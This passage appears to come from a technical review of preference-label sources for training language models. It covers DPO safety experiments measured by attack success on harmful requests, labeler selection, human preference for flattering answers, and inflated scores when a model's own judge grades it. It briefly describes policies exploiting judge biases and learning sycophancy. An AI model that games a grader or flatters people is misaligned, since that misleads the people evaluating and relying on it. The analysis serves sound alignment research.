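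Wang and colleagues trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, first with SFT on general and safety examples and then with DPO on several versions of a safety dataset. Every version used the same 10,000 prompts but took its answers or labels from different sources. GPT-4o then rated each model's answers to 100 harmful requests, and an attack counted as successful if the answer got the highest harm score. The table averages the results over the six models.

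| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer from the original dataset | The model's own | 57% |
| A larger open model's | The model's own | 55% |
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 54% |
| Best of six similar-sized models, by reward model | Worst of the same six | 28% |
| Original pair, human label | Original pair, human label | 26% |
| Best of 11 models, by reward model | Worst of the same 11 | 22% |
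| The model's own best, by reward model | The model's own worst | 14% |

These results are compatible with the finding of Lee and colleagues, who changed only the labels and kept the pairs of answers. The worst results in the table came from changing the answers. Human-preferred answers did as badly as GPT-4o's when the rejected answers came from the model in training, so the problem was not that a machine had supplied the label. The policy likely learns to recognize the author of the preferred answers, as Curci and colleagues suspected in delta learning.

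Two further observations support this explanation. When GPT-4o's answers were the preferred ones, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could separate preferred from rejected answers almost perfectly. When both answers came from the model itself, the loss fell slowly, and the preferred and rejected answers overlapped. Pairs whose answers were too hard to tell apart did not give the best results either, perhaps because their labels contained little information about safety.

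Wang and colleagues could not identify the misleading clue. They started with the version with human-preferred answers, where attacks on one model succeeded 51% of the time, and removed possible clues one at a time. The rate fell to 49% when they matched the answers' average lengths, but rose to 60% when they cleaned up the formatting and 53% when they matched the answers' relevance to the prompt. A team that checks its data only for length and formatting could miss the problem. Standard tests of knowledge and reasoning would not reveal it either, because average scores differed by no more than about two points between versions.

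Having the model write both answers is the best remedy in these experiments, but its lead depends on the safety test. On a cruder test that Wang and colleagues also used, which looks for refusal phrases, attacks succeeded 54% of the time for models trained on their own answers and 36% for those trained on the pool of 11 models. The method also needs a reward model that can recognize harm, and developers often train such models on human comparisons. The experiments also did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests, and the same omission makes Lee and colleagues' 88% hard to interpret.

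### Whose preferences the labels match

A judge's agreement rate averages over people, but people with different backgrounds may want different answers. Suppose 60% of a product's users belong to a group in which 90% prefer the shorter of two answers, and the other 40% belong to a group in which only 20% do. A judge that always picks the shorter answer agrees with 62% of users overall, but with only 20% of the second group.

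Full RLHF has the same problem if a project pools human labels from both groups. The shorter answer then wins 62% of the comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it higher for everyone. But a project that hires people can choose whom to ask, record which group each label came from and train separate reward models. A project that uses a judge can only describe a group in the prompt and hope the judge predicts that group's preferences correctly.

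The human labels in the main studies also came from narrow groups. Dubois and colleagues tested 34 crowdworkers and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' choices more than 70% of the time. The people whose policy preferences they reported were therefore selected partly for sharing the researchers' views. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's labellers in a similar way.

Neither Lee and colleagues nor Dubois and colleagues broke down their comparisons of trained policies by language, country or other group, so their averages can't show whether AI labels served some people worse than human labels did. A tie between the two kinds of labels among English-speaking crowdworkers is poor evidence that AI labels would work as well for an assistant in another language, where the AI judge may also be weaker.

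A project can measure part of this by collecting 200 labels from each group, which costs $134 per group at $0.67 a label. The margin of error for the judge's agreement with each group is then at most seven percentage points. If the agreement rates differ widely, the differences show where to spend the rest of the annotation budget.

### When the human label is the mistake

People also reward length and flattery, so a judge's departure from human labels is not always an error. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes human annotators as systematically preferring sycophantic answers. Full RLHF can therefore teach some of the same bad habits as an AI judge. In Dubois and colleagues' experiments, answers grew longer after training on either kind of feedback. Just choosing the best of 16 answers doubled the average length, from 278 characters to 570.

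One comparison shows that human judgements can be a poor measure of quality. Crowdworkers gave a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA policy trained on human labels a 55.1% win rate against Davinci003, and gave ChatGPT only 52.9%. The researchers had limited ChatGPT to 1,000 characters, and they think its shorter answers explain this surprising result. Simulated annotators gave ChatGPT 61.4% and a LLaMA policy trained on simulated labels 46.8%. They also preferred long answers, but their ranking, with ChatGPT first, was more plausible. The comparison is inexact because the two LLaMA policies learned from different labels, and the one the crowdworkers judged had learned from crowdworkers' preferences.

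Human labels can have other flaws. Anthropic's harmlessness labels favoured evasive answers, and Lee and colleagues' policy trained on human labels sometimes invented details.

Whether a synthetic label is wrong when it differs from people's preferences depends on what the labels are for. If they are meant to predict which answer users will choose, users' choices are the standard, even when users prefer flattery. If the goal is accurate advice, someone with the time and knowledge to check both answers should review a sample of the comparisons on which people and the judge disagree. Without that review, a rise in the agreement rate may only mean that the judge has learned to make the same mistakes as people.

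### Models graded by their own judges

Evaluation becomes circular when the judge that labelled the training data, or a similar one, also grades the finished model. The policy has learned to satisfy that judge, so its score includes any bias that the labels contained. On the log-odds scale, the measured advantage over another policy is

$$\ln\frac{w}{1-w} = g + s$$

where $w$ is the win rate, $g$ the true difference in quality, and $s$ the grader's bias in favour of habits that the policy learned from the labels. If the two policies are equally good and $s$ is only 0.2, the first one appears to win 55% of the time. Testing on more prompts would make that wrong result look more certain.

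Preference leakage gives an idea of how large $s$ is. The score of 5.2% in Li and colleagues' DPO experiment means that, if two students are evenly matched, each wins 52.6% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 47.4% when the other's teacher does. This gap of about five points is as large as the advantage of human labels over GPT-4's labels in Dubois and colleagues' human evaluation, and larger than the improvements reported for some training methods.

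Public rankings can have the same problem. AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 Preview as its judge, ranks three Vicuna models, which were trained on ChatGPT conversations, an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena does. It ranks GPT-4 Preview itself one place higher.

A grader from another developer helps only if it has different biases. The leakage score between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero, at −0.1% for one kind of student and 1.7% for the other. Because the score only compares one judge with another, this could mean either that both judges were unbiased or that both favored the same style. Li and colleagues found less leakage on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, so a benchmark that checks results directly provides better evidence where one exists.

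For everything else, people who did not label the training data should judge at least the final policy. Dubois and colleagues paid $242 per model for human evaluation, so a project that can't afford human labels for training may still be able to afford it.
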